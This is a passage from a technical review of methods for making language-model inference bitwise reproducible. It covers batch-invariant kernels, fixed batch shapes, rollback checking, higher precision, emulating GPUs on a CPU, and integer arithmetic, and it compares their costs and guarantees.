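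The constants stay fixed while the server runs. If they are not valid for a new batch, the server stops with an error instead of switching to another kernel.

Xin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s in both vLLM and SGLang, and Detent passed every applicable test for batch invariance. They measured the median time per output token with chat conversations and with scientific papers of about 8,000 tokens. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard server, and the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Each figure is an average over the loads for one type of traffic.

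The highest figures partly reflect overload. The researchers set the loads according to the standard server's capacity, and some of these loads exceeded the slower modes' capacity, so their queues kept growing. In two such cases, running each server within its own capacity reduced the difference, but the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode had statistically indistinguishable accuracy on school mathematics problems.

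Much of Detent's speed depends on tuning. With untuned constants, it was up to 233% slower on Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang. Constants tuned for chat also worked badly for long papers. In the worst case, the time per token was 4.17 times as high as with the right constants, and the median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds. A provider whose traffic changes would have to tune the constants again. Different constants can change the output, so anyone who wants to replay a request needs to know which ones were used.

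### Identical probabilities in serving and training

Reinforcement learning has so far provided the clearest test of whether bitwise agreement improves results. A model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Usually a serving program generates the answers, and separate training software recomputes their probabilities and adjusts the weights. In a simple version of the method, the weights θ change by

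μ · E[R(a) · ∇log π_train(a)],

where the average E is over answers a drawn from the server's probabilities, π_serve. R(a) is the score, ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights, and μ sets the size of the step. This is correct "on-policy" learning only if π_train and π_serve are equal. Rounding makes them differ even when both programs have the same weights, so the training software learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote.

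Batch invariance alone does not make the training software's results equal to the server's, because the server decodes an answer token by token, while the training software processes the finished answer all at once, as in prefill. The kernels must also give identical bits in both programs, and in both prefill and decode.

Thinking Machines achieved this in an experiment on mathematics problems with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary training collapsed partway through, and the difference between the two sets of probabilities rose sharply around step 318. Training with bitwise-identical probabilities went smoothly without any correction. Ordinary training also went smoothly with importance weighting, which corrects for the mismatch by weighting answers according to the ratio of the two probabilities.

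The tree-based kernels also improved training. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. The server used four GPUs for each multiplication and the training software used one. The trained model solved 73% of problems on the first attempt when the server's probabilities exactly matched the training software's, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone, and 60% with standard kernels.

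When Xin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for 100 steps with Detent, the training software reproduced the server's probability for every token. With standard software, the probabilities matched for between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens, depending on the step. Generating each token took 3% longer with Detent.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a recipe known to collapse in BF16. The standard run's average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its success rate on AIME problems fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. The Detent run remained stable through step 600 and reached a reward of 0.843, but took 1.18 times as long per token. Because they chose the recipe for its instability, the comparison shows that rounding differences can ruin a training run, but not how often they do.

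## Fixing the batch shape, rolling back or adding precision

A server can also get repeatable results from ordinary fast kernels if it controls the shape of the batches they receive. Most of these kernels are position-invariant, so a request gets the same bits whenever its batch has the same number of rows of the same length. Zhao and colleagues found this property in the standard kernels for matrix multiplication, RMSNorm and softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights). They list ring all-reduce and attention with split-KV as exceptions, so a system that relies on position invariance has to replace the first and restrict the second.

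### CoRun: prompts one at a time, then 256 rows

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built on vLLM, treats prefill and decode differently. Prompts vary too much in length to pad to one size, so the server prefills each prompt alone. If a prompt is too long for one pass, the server cuts it into fixed-size chunks and finishes them all before it starts another prompt. Attention can keep split-KV during prefill because a prompt that runs alone gets the same splits every time.

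In decode, each request contributes one row. The server in CoRun's tests always sent 256 rows through the network, filling unused rows with dummy tokens. Position invariance keeps the results the same when some requests finish and others move to different rows. The 256 requests can still have texts of any length, and the attention kernel may split their caches differently depending on the mix, so CoRun turns split-KV off in decode. It also uses an all-reduce with a fixed tree of additions.

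One decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds on the standard server, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Zhao and colleagues also measured throughput on three large models, using code-editing tasks, artificial requests of fixed lengths, and traffic recorded from Microsoft's Azure service. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant mode. In one case its throughput was higher than the standard server's, because DeepSeek-V3's attention code runs faster when prefill and decode are never batched together.

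The gains were smallest on the recorded traffic. A few very long replies kept the server running after the others had finished, and by then nearly all of the 256 rows were padding. In one test, with 300 requests to Qwen3-235B, the standard server finished in 37 seconds and the batch-invariant mode in 124. CoRun spent the first 30 seconds on prefill alone, then decoded at up to 83% of the standard server's peak speed. Prefilling prompts one by one accounts for most of CoRun's remaining slowdown. Turning split-KV off slowed it by another 15% to 41% when prompt lengths varied, but only 1% to 9% when they were similar.

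With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when it padded to more than 64 rows. The operator has to choose the number of rows before starting the server. Too many rows waste computation when traffic is light, and too few leave requests waiting. Padding to 128 rows instead of 256 may also change the bits, so reproducing an output may require the same number of rows. CoRun therefore suits jobs that keep a server busy and need every reply to be repeatable, such as running a large benchmark or generating answers for reinforcement learning.

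### BlockLock: prompts in rows of a fixed width

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) processes several prompts together in prefill. Ordinary padding extends every prompt to the length of the longest one in the batch, so a neighbour can change the shape. A 150-token prompt is padded to 160 tokens next to a 160-token prompt, and to 180 next to a 180-token one. BlockLock instead sorts prompts into length classes whose widths are multiples of 64. If the 150-token prompt belongs to the class of width 192, it is padded to 192 tokens whichever prompts from that class share its batch.

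BlockLock has two modes. In Rows, each of the B prompts fills one row of width W, and all B requests then decode together. In Pack, the server puts the prompts end to end in a single line of B × W places, with the protected request last and filler before it. Suppose two requests share a line of 384 places and the protected prompt has 192 tokens. The server adds 12 places of filler if the neighbour has 180 tokens and 92 if it has 100, so the protected prompt always occupies places 193 to 384. After prefill, the server decodes only the protected request, so Pack is useful when the neighbours need no reply, for example when the server is only scoring their text.

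Both modes guarantee less than batch invariance. The neighbours' content may change, and their lengths may vary within the class, but the batch size B must stay the same. Reproducing a reply later requires the same B and W.

To test the guarantee, Qi and colleagues ran each protected prompt ten times alongside different prompts in the batch, using five dense models and three types of GPU. In all 1,316 single-GPU settings, both modes gave the same tokens and the same 20 highest logits at every step across runs. With ordinary padding, only 52.59% of pairs of runs produced the same text.

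A fixed shape helps only if the kernels are deterministic from run to run. On an H100, PyTorch's default settings chose a nondeterministic attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt three times with nothing else in the batch and got three different texts. In one comparison, a logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, and two tokens had swapped places. The runs agreed after the researchers turned off this kernel and TF32, a format with only ten fraction bits that NVIDIA GPUs can use for FP32 multiplications. In vLLM, they also had to limit attention to a single split.

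With four requests of 64 output tokens each, Rows took on average 5.4% longer than standard vLLM on Qwen3-14B and 6.9% longer on Qwen3-8B, across eight benchmarks. vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long as standard vLLM. Rows' overhead depends on how well prompts fit their class. On one group of four code-editing requests, Rows in PyTorch took 43.5% longer than ordinary padding, while on a group from the recorded Azure traffic it took 2.1% longer. The requests in each group all started together and generated the same number of tokens, so the timings don't show how BlockLock performs when requests arrive and finish at different times.

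### LLM-42: generate, check and roll back

LLM-42, the system of Gond and colleagues, lets the batch change freely during decode and repairs the output afterwards. It borrows from speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. In LLM-42 the same model drafts and checks, so the two can disagree only through rounding. The server works as follows:

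1. It prefills the prompt without mixing in other prompts. This gives a repeatable first token.
2. It decodes a few candidate tokens in the ordinary, changing batch.
3. It runs the last confirmed token and the candidates through the network again in one pass. This pass always has the same number of tokens, called the window, and dummy tokens fill a window that is too short.
4. It compares the candidates with the tokens that this pass picks. It releases every candidate before the first mismatch, plus the pass's own token at the mismatch. If all candidates match, it releases one extra token, which the pass has computed anyway.
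5. It deletes the rest, replaces the released tokens' cached keys and values with those from the pass, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the window is four tokens long and prefill has produced "He" as the first word of an answer about Feynman's birthplace.

| Round | Candidates | Tokens in the checking pass | Tokens the pass picks | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | was, born, near | He, was, born, near | was, born, in, Boston | was, born, in |
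| 2 | New, York, City | in, New, York, City | New, York, City, in | New, York, City, in |

In round 1 the third candidate fails, so the server rolls back. It drops "near" and releases "in" instead. It also drops "Boston", because the pass computed that word as a continuation of "He was born near". Round 2 starts from "in" and needs no rollback. Each round releases at least one token, so the server makes progress even if every candidate fails.

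The checking pass needs position invariance because a rollback changes where later windows start. In another run, round 1 might produce "in" on the first try and release four tokens, and all later windows would start one place further on. The same token would then sit at a different place in its window, where it must still get the same result. Gond and colleagues therefore use attention with a single split and an all-reduce with a consistent order for the checking pass. The fast decode can use any kernels.

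The length of the window involves a trade-off. Checking a few tokens at a time uses the GPU poorly and cost up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a window of 512. But a longer window loses more work at a mismatch. If each token flips with a small probability p, a window of k tokens contains a flip with probability of about kp. On average a flip wastes half the window, so the wasted share is about

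kp / 2.

Gond and colleagues measured the 6.81% waste under live traffic with k = 32. It corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.43%, close to the 0.48% that Chu and colleagues found on the same model. With k = 256, the waste was 46.41%. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in one pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests. At 12 requests per second, all needing determinism, checking requests together reduced the time within which 99% of them finished from 56 seconds to about 35, using the best window length both with and without grouping.

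### How often rollbacks occur and what they cost

In Gond and colleagues' test with live arrivals, more than half of the requests finished without a rollback. When they submitted 4,096 chat requests at once, the server rolled back 96 times. With long scientific papers as prompts, it rolled back 3,351 times, an average of less than once per request.

In the original test of LLM-42, with a window of 64, the server discarded only 0.32% of its candidates for chat requests submitted at once. Zhao and colleagues found far more waste when they tested it on chat requests with the same window: 17.94% on Qwen3-8B, 24.25% on Qwen3-32B and 45.41% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that the last model, a mixture of experts, does worst because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. The two tests used different models and probably different loads, so they don't show how much each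 contributes to the gap.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that users can ask for determinism on individual requests. In the test where one of eleven requests needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode lost more than half of its throughput, while LLM-42 lost 2%. The slowdown grows with the share of requests that need determinism. The table shows the median wait for the first token at 18 chat requests per second.

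| Server | Share of requests that need determinism | Median wait (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SGLang | none | 29.8 |
| LLM-42 | 2% | 30.2 |
| LLM-42 | 10% | 32.2 |
| LLM-42 | 50% | 50.7 |
| LLM-42 | 100% | 57.1 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | any | 76.2 |

When every request needs determinism, studies disagree on whether LLM-42 is faster than batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues tested eight workloads with all requests available from the start. LLM-42 had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven and 6% lower throughput in the eighth. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. They point out that with 256 active requests and a window of 64, an average of four requests fill their window at every decode step, so the server is checking almost constantly.

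The LLM-42 prototype also briefly stops all requests during each check, including those that don't need checking. It can't reuse a prefix cache across requests or turns of a conversation, because prefill and decode add numbers in different orders.

Chu and colleagues' MarginGate reduces computation by checking only tokens with a small logit gap. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, it restored identical texts on Llama-3.1-8B while checking 18.56% of decode steps. Checking fewer tokens weakens the guarantee, because MarginGate would miss a flip at a gap above the chosen threshold.

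### Computing in FP32

With higher precision, the order of additions can still change, but the resulting differences are much smaller. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 99.9% of the disturbances to the logit gap were below about 0.00006 in FP32. A disturbance that small can swap two logits only if they are extremely close, which explains why no token flipped in FP32.

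Yuan and colleagues tested higher precision in the same 12 configurations across which nearly every MATH500 answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had differed in BF16. In FP32, only 2.2% of the answers differed, and the spread in the model's AIME score fell from 9.15 points to zero. FP16 helped less reliably, reducing that spread to 5.74 points but increasing the other reasoning model's from 4.60 to 6.00.

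FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights of the matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use. The conversion is exact, since FP32 can represent every BF16 value, and all additions are then done in FP32. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. Its multiplications are still slower than in BF16 because they are done in FP32.

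### Training a model to have wider gaps

A model whose top two logits are further apart can tolerate larger rounding differences. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models with an extra penalty for narrow gaps. For each token, the quantity that training reduces is

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − g),

where L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, g is the logit gap, m is the desired gap and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term is zero wherever the gap already exceeds m. It uses the model's own top two tokens, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version pushed up the correct token instead, which often brought a lower-ranked token level with the leader and created new near-ties.

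They set m to 2Q, where Q is the 99.9th percentile of disturbance size. They reason that the top logit may fall by Q while the second rises by Q. But Q already measures the change in the gap between the two, so a gap just above Q would be enough, and the factor of two is a safety margin. Of the five values tested, 2Q also reduced fragile tokens the most for each unit of lost prediction quality.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the penalty reduced flips on school mathematics problems from 197 to 128 and the share of changed answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell from 35.94% to 33.06%. The penalty did not help on programming exercises, where slightly more answers changed than before. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained eight models, each with at most about half a billion parameters, and three did not benefit as predicted.

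The training made flips rarer but didn't lower the gap at which a flip can occur. The median gap at flips was 0.125 before and after. The penalty makes small gaps less common but doesn't eliminate them, and rounding on the GPU is as coarse as before. A system like MarginGate would therefore need about the same threshold after this training and would only run its check somewhat less often. Forcing every gap to be large would damage the model. At four times the preferred m, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 39.5% on one model.

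### When rare flips are acceptable

Batch invariance must hold for every batch, so a low flip rate isn't enough. If we treat the 32,640 FP32 steps without a flip as independent, we can rule out a rate above about 0.009% per token with 95% confidence. At that limit, a 10,000-token answer would still change about 60% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't infer much about a particular prompt from an average. A prompt where two tokens are almost exactly tied at some step may flip in many batches, and someone who controls the other requests could look for a batch that flips it.

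A tester who compares benchmark scores can often tolerate this. If 2.2% of 500 answers differ, and all 11 of them change between right and wrong, the score would typically move by √11 / 500, or about 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues measured a spread of 0.12 points in FP32. But an auditor who replays 1,000 genuine records would find about 22 mismatches at the same rate, and each could look like tampering.

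The overheads in the table below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Qi and colleagues timed their imitation of CoRun and found it more than three times as slow as BlockLock's Rows mode. But they gave it four requests and padded them to 256 rows, which is close to the worst case for CoRun. With prompts padded to 4,096 tokens, the imitation was slightly faster than Rows. The figures for BlockLock leave out queueing, which the LLM-42 and Detent tests include. The FP32 and LayerCast tests also varied the type and number of GPUs, which is a harder test than changing the other requests in the batch.

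| Method | Guarantee | What must stay fixed | Measured cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same bits in any batch | Deployment | More than twice the latency in BlockLock's comparison | Varied traffic that all needs determinism |
| Detent | Same bits in any batch | Deployment, tuned constants | 4% to 17% more time per token | Traffic that is predictable enough to tune for |
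| CoRun | Same bits in any batch | Deployment, number of padded rows | 68% longer decode step with 32 requests | Full servers where every request needs determinism |
| BlockLock, Rows | Same bits with any neighbours of the same length class | Deployment, batch size, row width | 5.4% to 6.9% on short benchmarks, 43.5% on one code-editing group | Groups of prompts with similar lengths |
| BlockLock, Pack | As for Rows, for one request | Deployment, batch size, line length | Neighbours get no reply | Auditing a single request |
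| LLM-42 | Same tokens in any batch | Deployment, shape of the checking pass | 2% lower throughput with one deterministic request in eleven, more as the share grows | Services where few requests need determinism |
| FP32 | None (2.2% of answers differed) | Model and number format | Twice the memory and time of BF16 | Benchmark scores |
| LayerCast | None (under 3.4% differed) | Model and number formats | FP32 arithmetic, with 34% less memory than FP32 | Benchmark scores when memory is short |
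| Margin fine-tuning | None (38.1% differed) | Trained weights, type of task | 2.9 points of accuracy, no cost when serving | Reducing flips on one known task |

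## Getting the same bits on different hardware

Batch-invariant kernels and fixed batch shapes give identical bits only when the type of GPU stays the same. The same program with the same batch can still give different results on an A100 and an H100. An auditor who owns different hardware from the provider, or who replays a request after the provider has replaced its machines, needs the original type of GPU, an exact emulation of it, or arithmetic that gives the same result on every chip.

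### What changes from one GPU to another

The order in which a tensor-core instruction adds numbers varies between GPU generations. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out this order by feeding small matrices with carefully chosen values to several NVIDIA chips. On Ampere GPUs such as the A100, a 16-bit instruction adds the running total and eight products, then adds the other eight products to the result. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, it adds the running total and all 16 products in one step.

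To add several numbers in one step, the tensor core lines them up by place value, as in column addition on paper, and cuts off any digits too far below the largest number. If the largest number is 1, Ampere keeps binary digits down to 2⁻²⁴ and Hopper keeps them down to 2⁻²⁵. Suppose the first eight products include 1 and −1, one of the last eight is 2⁻³⁰, and everything else is zero. Ampere adds the first eight products in one step and gets 0, then adds the last eight and gets 2⁻³⁰. Hopper adds all sixteen in one step, so it cuts off 2⁻³⁰ when lining it up with the 1, and the result is 0. Hopper can also be more accurate than Ampere, since it would keep a product of 2⁻²⁵ in the same step as the 1 and −1, while Ampere would cut it off.

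Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's chips truncate when they accumulate, meaning that they drop the extra digits without rounding. Badash and colleagues found that Ampere does. When they added 1, −1 and 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, the chip returned 2⁻²⁴, whereas rounding a tie to the nearest even digit would have given 2⁻²³. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, deny that NVIDIA's chips round towards zero in this way. Cankaya's emulator truncates and matches the A100 in every bit tested, which suggests that the A100 truncates. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, describe eleven GPUs that differ in how many products they add at once, how many extra digits they keep and how they round the result.

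The exponentials in attention and the square roots in RMSNorm also cause differences between chips. IEEE 754 prescribes the exact result of an addition or multiplication, but it lets chip designers approximate these functions. NVIDIA's GPUs compute them with special circuits whose built-in tables depend on the GPU generation. Cankaya found that the circuits' results can be up to two floating-point steps from the correctly rounded value.

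The GPU type also affects which kernel a library runs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same seven matrix multiplications through cuBLAS on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using LayerCast's method, which computes in FP32. The A100 and L40S gave different bits for all seven, and the H100 matched each of the other GPUs on only two or three. Cooper and colleagues attribute the matches to cuBLAS happening to choose the same kernel on both GPUs.

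Cankaya measured the combined effect by running one prompt of 1,134 tokens through Qwen2.5-7B on seven GPU products. The table shows how much the values passed between the model's layers differed across GPUs. A distance of zero means the bits were identical.

| | A100 | A40 | H100, H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100, H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
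| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A40 and A100 gave different results although both are Ampere chips, so GPUs of the same generation don't always match. Badash and colleagues report that GPUs of the L40S's generation add numbers in the same structure as Ampere GPUs. If so, the difference between the L40S and the A100 probably comes from kernel choice or the special functions.

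### Allowing only one type of GPU

The simplest solution is to require the same type of GPU, as Qi and colleagues do for BlockLock. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference service whose results others can check by repeating the computation. It reports that outputs matched in 100% of tests on the same GPU model, even in different machines, and in 0% of tests between an A100 and an H100.

The EigenAI team also fixed the versions of CUDA and the GPU driver. One of their failures came from faulty memory, and they dealt with it by turning on ECC, which detects and corrects flipped bits. Cards of the same type can therefore produce different outputs if one is defective, although Cankaya saw no such case.

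This approach doesn't slow inference, but a provider with several types of GPU has to reserve one type for requests that may need a replay, and must keep some of those GPUs for as long as a replay might be needed. Related products are sometimes interchangeable, as the H100 and H200 were in Cankaya's test. That test covered only one prompt and three batch sizes, and a library might use different kernels on the two GPUs at other batch sizes.

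### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

Cankaya's emulator uses only a CPU to compute what a given NVIDIA GPU would have produced. For each tensor-core step on an A100, it aligns the products in a 26-bit window, with two bits before the binary point and 24 after it. It drops whatever falls outside the window, adds the rest as integers and truncates the total to FP32. The window's position depends on the running total, so the emulator has to process the blocks of products in the same order as the GPU kernel.

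For the special functions, Cankaya ran the GPU's own instructions on every possible input and saved the results. The table for powers of two takes up 4 GB. The emulator also has to round to BF16 wherever the GPU does, and fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding wherever the compiler does.

Cankaya first built the emulator for CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library whose kernels are documented. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source and chooses kernels in no obvious pattern. Cankaya therefore queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would run at each matrix size and recorded the results in a separate catalogue for each type of GPU. Each kernel in the catalogue corresponds to one of four ways of grouping a sum. The catalogue is necessary because the two libraries can differ in many of their outputs. In one multiplication on an L40 with 256 tokens, 71% of the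 outputs differed.

The tests used Qwen3-4B. Its layers alternate between attention and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. For a feed-forward block, the emulator matched every intermediate number on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For an attention block on 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million numbers compared. On the A100, Cankaya also ran the entire model on texts of 32 and 250 tokens and again found no differences. An error in any of the millions of sums would have shown up in the comparison.

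The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs and does not cover mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya expects these models to need no new kinds of arithmetic, but has not tested this. In the one known failure, on the H100 with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the outputs of one multiplication were wrong because cuBLAS had used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet. An auditor can use the emulator only if the provider has recorded the batch sizes, software versions and other settings.

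*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the order of addition inside such closed kernels. The method fills a long sum with zeros except for 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number, 2⁻¹⁵. If the kernel adds the tiny number to a total that still contains 1,024, rounding removes it. If the two large numbers have already cancelled, or are in another part of the sum, the tiny number survives. In one test with 576 products on a GB300 GPU, the tiny number stayed at the start while the adjacent pair of large numbers moved along the sum. The result was zero until the pair reached position 192, so the first part of the sum was 192 products long. Continuing in this way showed that cuBLAS had split the sum into three equal parts.

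Yang and colleagues used these findings to write their own kernels, which gave the same bits as cuBLAS for 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix sizes on the GB300. In the other 60, cuBLAS had a bug that left out the end of the sum. For example, with 8,648 products, one version of the library added only the first 8,640, while an older version on the same GPU added them all. The new kernels also matched cuBLAS on the H100, except where the bug occurred, so the gap in Cankaya's emulator can probably be closed. But each comparison used the same type of GPU for both kernels, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether the new kernels give the same bits on different types.

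### How slow exact imitation is

Badash and colleagues used their findings about tensor cores to build a set of simulators, also called Hawkeye, that run on a CPU. The simulators cover the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations (Ada Lovelace includes the L40S) and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. Their results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, not attention as a whole operation, and Badash and colleagues have not yet used it to run a complete model.

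Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, the matrix multiplications for a model with eight billion parameters would take about six seconds per token, or more than an hour and a half for 1,000 tokens. Badash and colleagues consider this tolerable because an auditor needs to repeat a computation only once, and their code is not yet optimised. An auditor could check a few suspicious replies this way, but not a whole day's traffic.

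### Models that run partly on a CPU

The same problem can occur inside a single computer. Mixture-of-experts models are often too large for one GPU's memory, so some programs run part of the experts on the GPU and the rest on the CPU. In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested llama.cpp on 56 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B. After they moved the experts of 12 layers from the CPU to the GPU, only five of the 56 outputs stayed the same. By default, llama.cpp sets the number of experts on the GPU based on how much of its memory is free at startup. When another process occupied 4 GiB of that memory, 13 of 16 outputs changed.

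Gu and colleagues solved this by making the GPU reproduce the CPU's arithmetic. Their GPU kernel multiplies and adds the same pairs of numbers in the same order as the CPU, with the same rounding. The CPU computes one function using an approximate reciprocal instruction that no GPU instruction reproduces. The function's input is always a BF16 number, which has only 65,536 possible values, so the GPU looks up the CPU's result in a table. The GPU also adds up the experts' results in a fixed order, whichever device computed them.

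On all three models tested, the outputs were bitwise identical no matter where the experts ran. The system was also 1.26 times as fast on average as the fastest alternative, partly because it compresses the experts losslessly. The CPU was the bottleneck, so the GPU had spare time for exact imitation, which it would not have on a server that runs the whole model on GPUs.

### Prescribing the arithmetic for every GPU

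A program can use only operations that all chips perform identically, instead of imitating one chip's behavior. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, does this by replacing a model's linear layers, which are matrix multiplications with stored weights. It avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's ordinary FP32 multiply-add instruction, whose result IEEE 754 specifies exactly. It also splits long sums at fixed places and chooses each kernel from the matrix size alone. The usual practice is to time several versions of a kernel on each GPU and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues did that for nine matrix sizes on three types of GPU, the same version was fastest on all three types for only three of the sizes.

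ReproFuse gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 for all seven multiplications on which cuBLAS had failed. It ran complete models 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in BF16 and converts them inside the kernel. But LayerCast is itself slow, and doing without tensor cores slows inference considerably when there is a lot to compute, as in prefill. Badash and colleagues say tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as ordinary cores for some calculations. ReproFuse also leaves attention, normalisation and sampling unchanged, so it doesn't yet guarantee the same bits for a complete model.

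Cooper and colleagues also found differences caused by the prompt rather than arithmetic. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so when tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others. Up to 37.6% of results differed for that reason alone. Anyone comparing machines should therefore check that the input tokens are identical before looking for causes in the hardware.

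### Computing with whole numbers

ReproFuse still depends on a fixed order of addition. The order doesn't matter for integers, because a computer adds them without rounding. As long as every total fits in the available bits, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) both equal the exact sum.

Processors differ in how they handle a total that doesn't fit. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. On most processors, a total that is too large wraps around to the other end of the range, so 100 + 100 becomes −56. Subtracting 100 then wraps back to 100, the correct answer, so order still makes no difference. If the processor instead stops at the largest value, 100 + 100 becomes 127 and subtracting 100 leaves 27, whereas adding 100 and −100 first would have given 100.

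*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, a program that runs the whole model in integer arithmetic. It converts each weight once into an integer between −265,720 and 265,720, with one scale shared by the whole matrix. Before each matrix multiplication, it converts the inputs to integers too. If both factors stay within that range, a 64-bit total can hold the sum of about 130 million products, far more than any layer needs. The program looks up exponentials in a table of integers and computes square roots with an integer method. It rounds when it rescales a result, always by the same rule and at the same point.

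Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 512 tokens on an Apple M3 Max, which uses the ARM instruction set, and on an AMD server processor, which uses x86. Karim then compared SHA-256 digests of the logits from the two machines. These are short codes that would almost certainly differ if even one bit of the logits did. The digests matched, and they still matched when the program used many threads and the processors' vector instructions, which regroup the sums. Using the threads and vector instructions reduced the running time from 133.7 seconds to 11.4.

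That is about 45 tokens per second for a very small model, and Karim does not claim that tritify is faster than ordinary inference. Tritify also uses more memory; the much larger GLM-4.5-Air needs 427 GB, twice its size in BF16. Converting the weights and activations to integers changes the model slightly, which can change an answer, but every machine then gives the same answer. On the 512-token test, the highest-ranked token matched the floating-point version at 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties.

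Tritify is not batch-invariant because, like some FP8 servers, it computes one scale for the whole batch. Karim says another program, Barry's DetLLM, avoids this and produces the same digest for Qwen3-0.6B on two generations of NVIDIA GPU and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors. For tritify, Karim has shown agreement between CPU and GPU only for a single matrix multiplication. The results come from a company preprint that does not yet include everything needed to repeat them.

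Matching digests prove that machines computed the same result, but that result can still be wrong. In the preprint, Karim split the model OLMoE-1B-7B across six machines with two instruction sets and got the same digest as on one machine. But that version of the program used the wrong value for a small constant in the normalisation layers, and it chose the same experts as the original model in only 45.5% of routing decisions. After Karim corrected the constant, the program agreed with the original model in 508 of 512 decisions.

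### Floating-point sums that ignore the order

Floating-point sums can be made to give the same result in any order. James Demmel, Willow Ahrens and Hong Diep Nguyen developed practical methods for this and released them in the ReproBLAS library. The methods cut every number at the same decimal or binary place and add the pieces separately. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) calls the pieces vertical slices.

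A machine that keeps three significant digits can add 100 and five copies of 0.4 in any order and get the same result if it first splits each number at the decimal point. The whole parts are 100 and five zeros, which add up to 100. The fractional parts are 0 and five copies of 0.4, which add up to 2.0. No step in either sum needs more than three digits, so the machine never rounds, whatever the order. It then adds the two totals to get 102.

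A computer can make the cut with ordinary floating-point operations. It picks a large number a and computes, for each number b,

q = (a + b) − a and r = b − q.

With a = 500 and b = 23.4, the three-digit machine rounds 523.4 to 523, so q is 23 and r is 0.4. All the q's are multiples of the same unit, so adding them works like adding integers. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018), which applies the method to databases, notes that a must be large enough for every intermediate total. Otherwise the totals need more digits than the format has, and the result depends on the order again.

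Language-model servers do not normally use such methods, and the main reason appears to be the extra computation. With two slices, each number takes five operations instead of one: three to cut it and two to add the pieces. Tensor cores can't cut the numbers at all, because software can't access the individual products inside an instruction. Yang and colleagues discuss two other ways to get exact sums. One keeps a total thousands of bits long, and the other splits each number into 8-bit integers that a GPU can multiply exactly. Both take several times as much work as ordinary multiplication. Karim likewise says that reproducible floating-point arithmetic takes extra work and is not the default.

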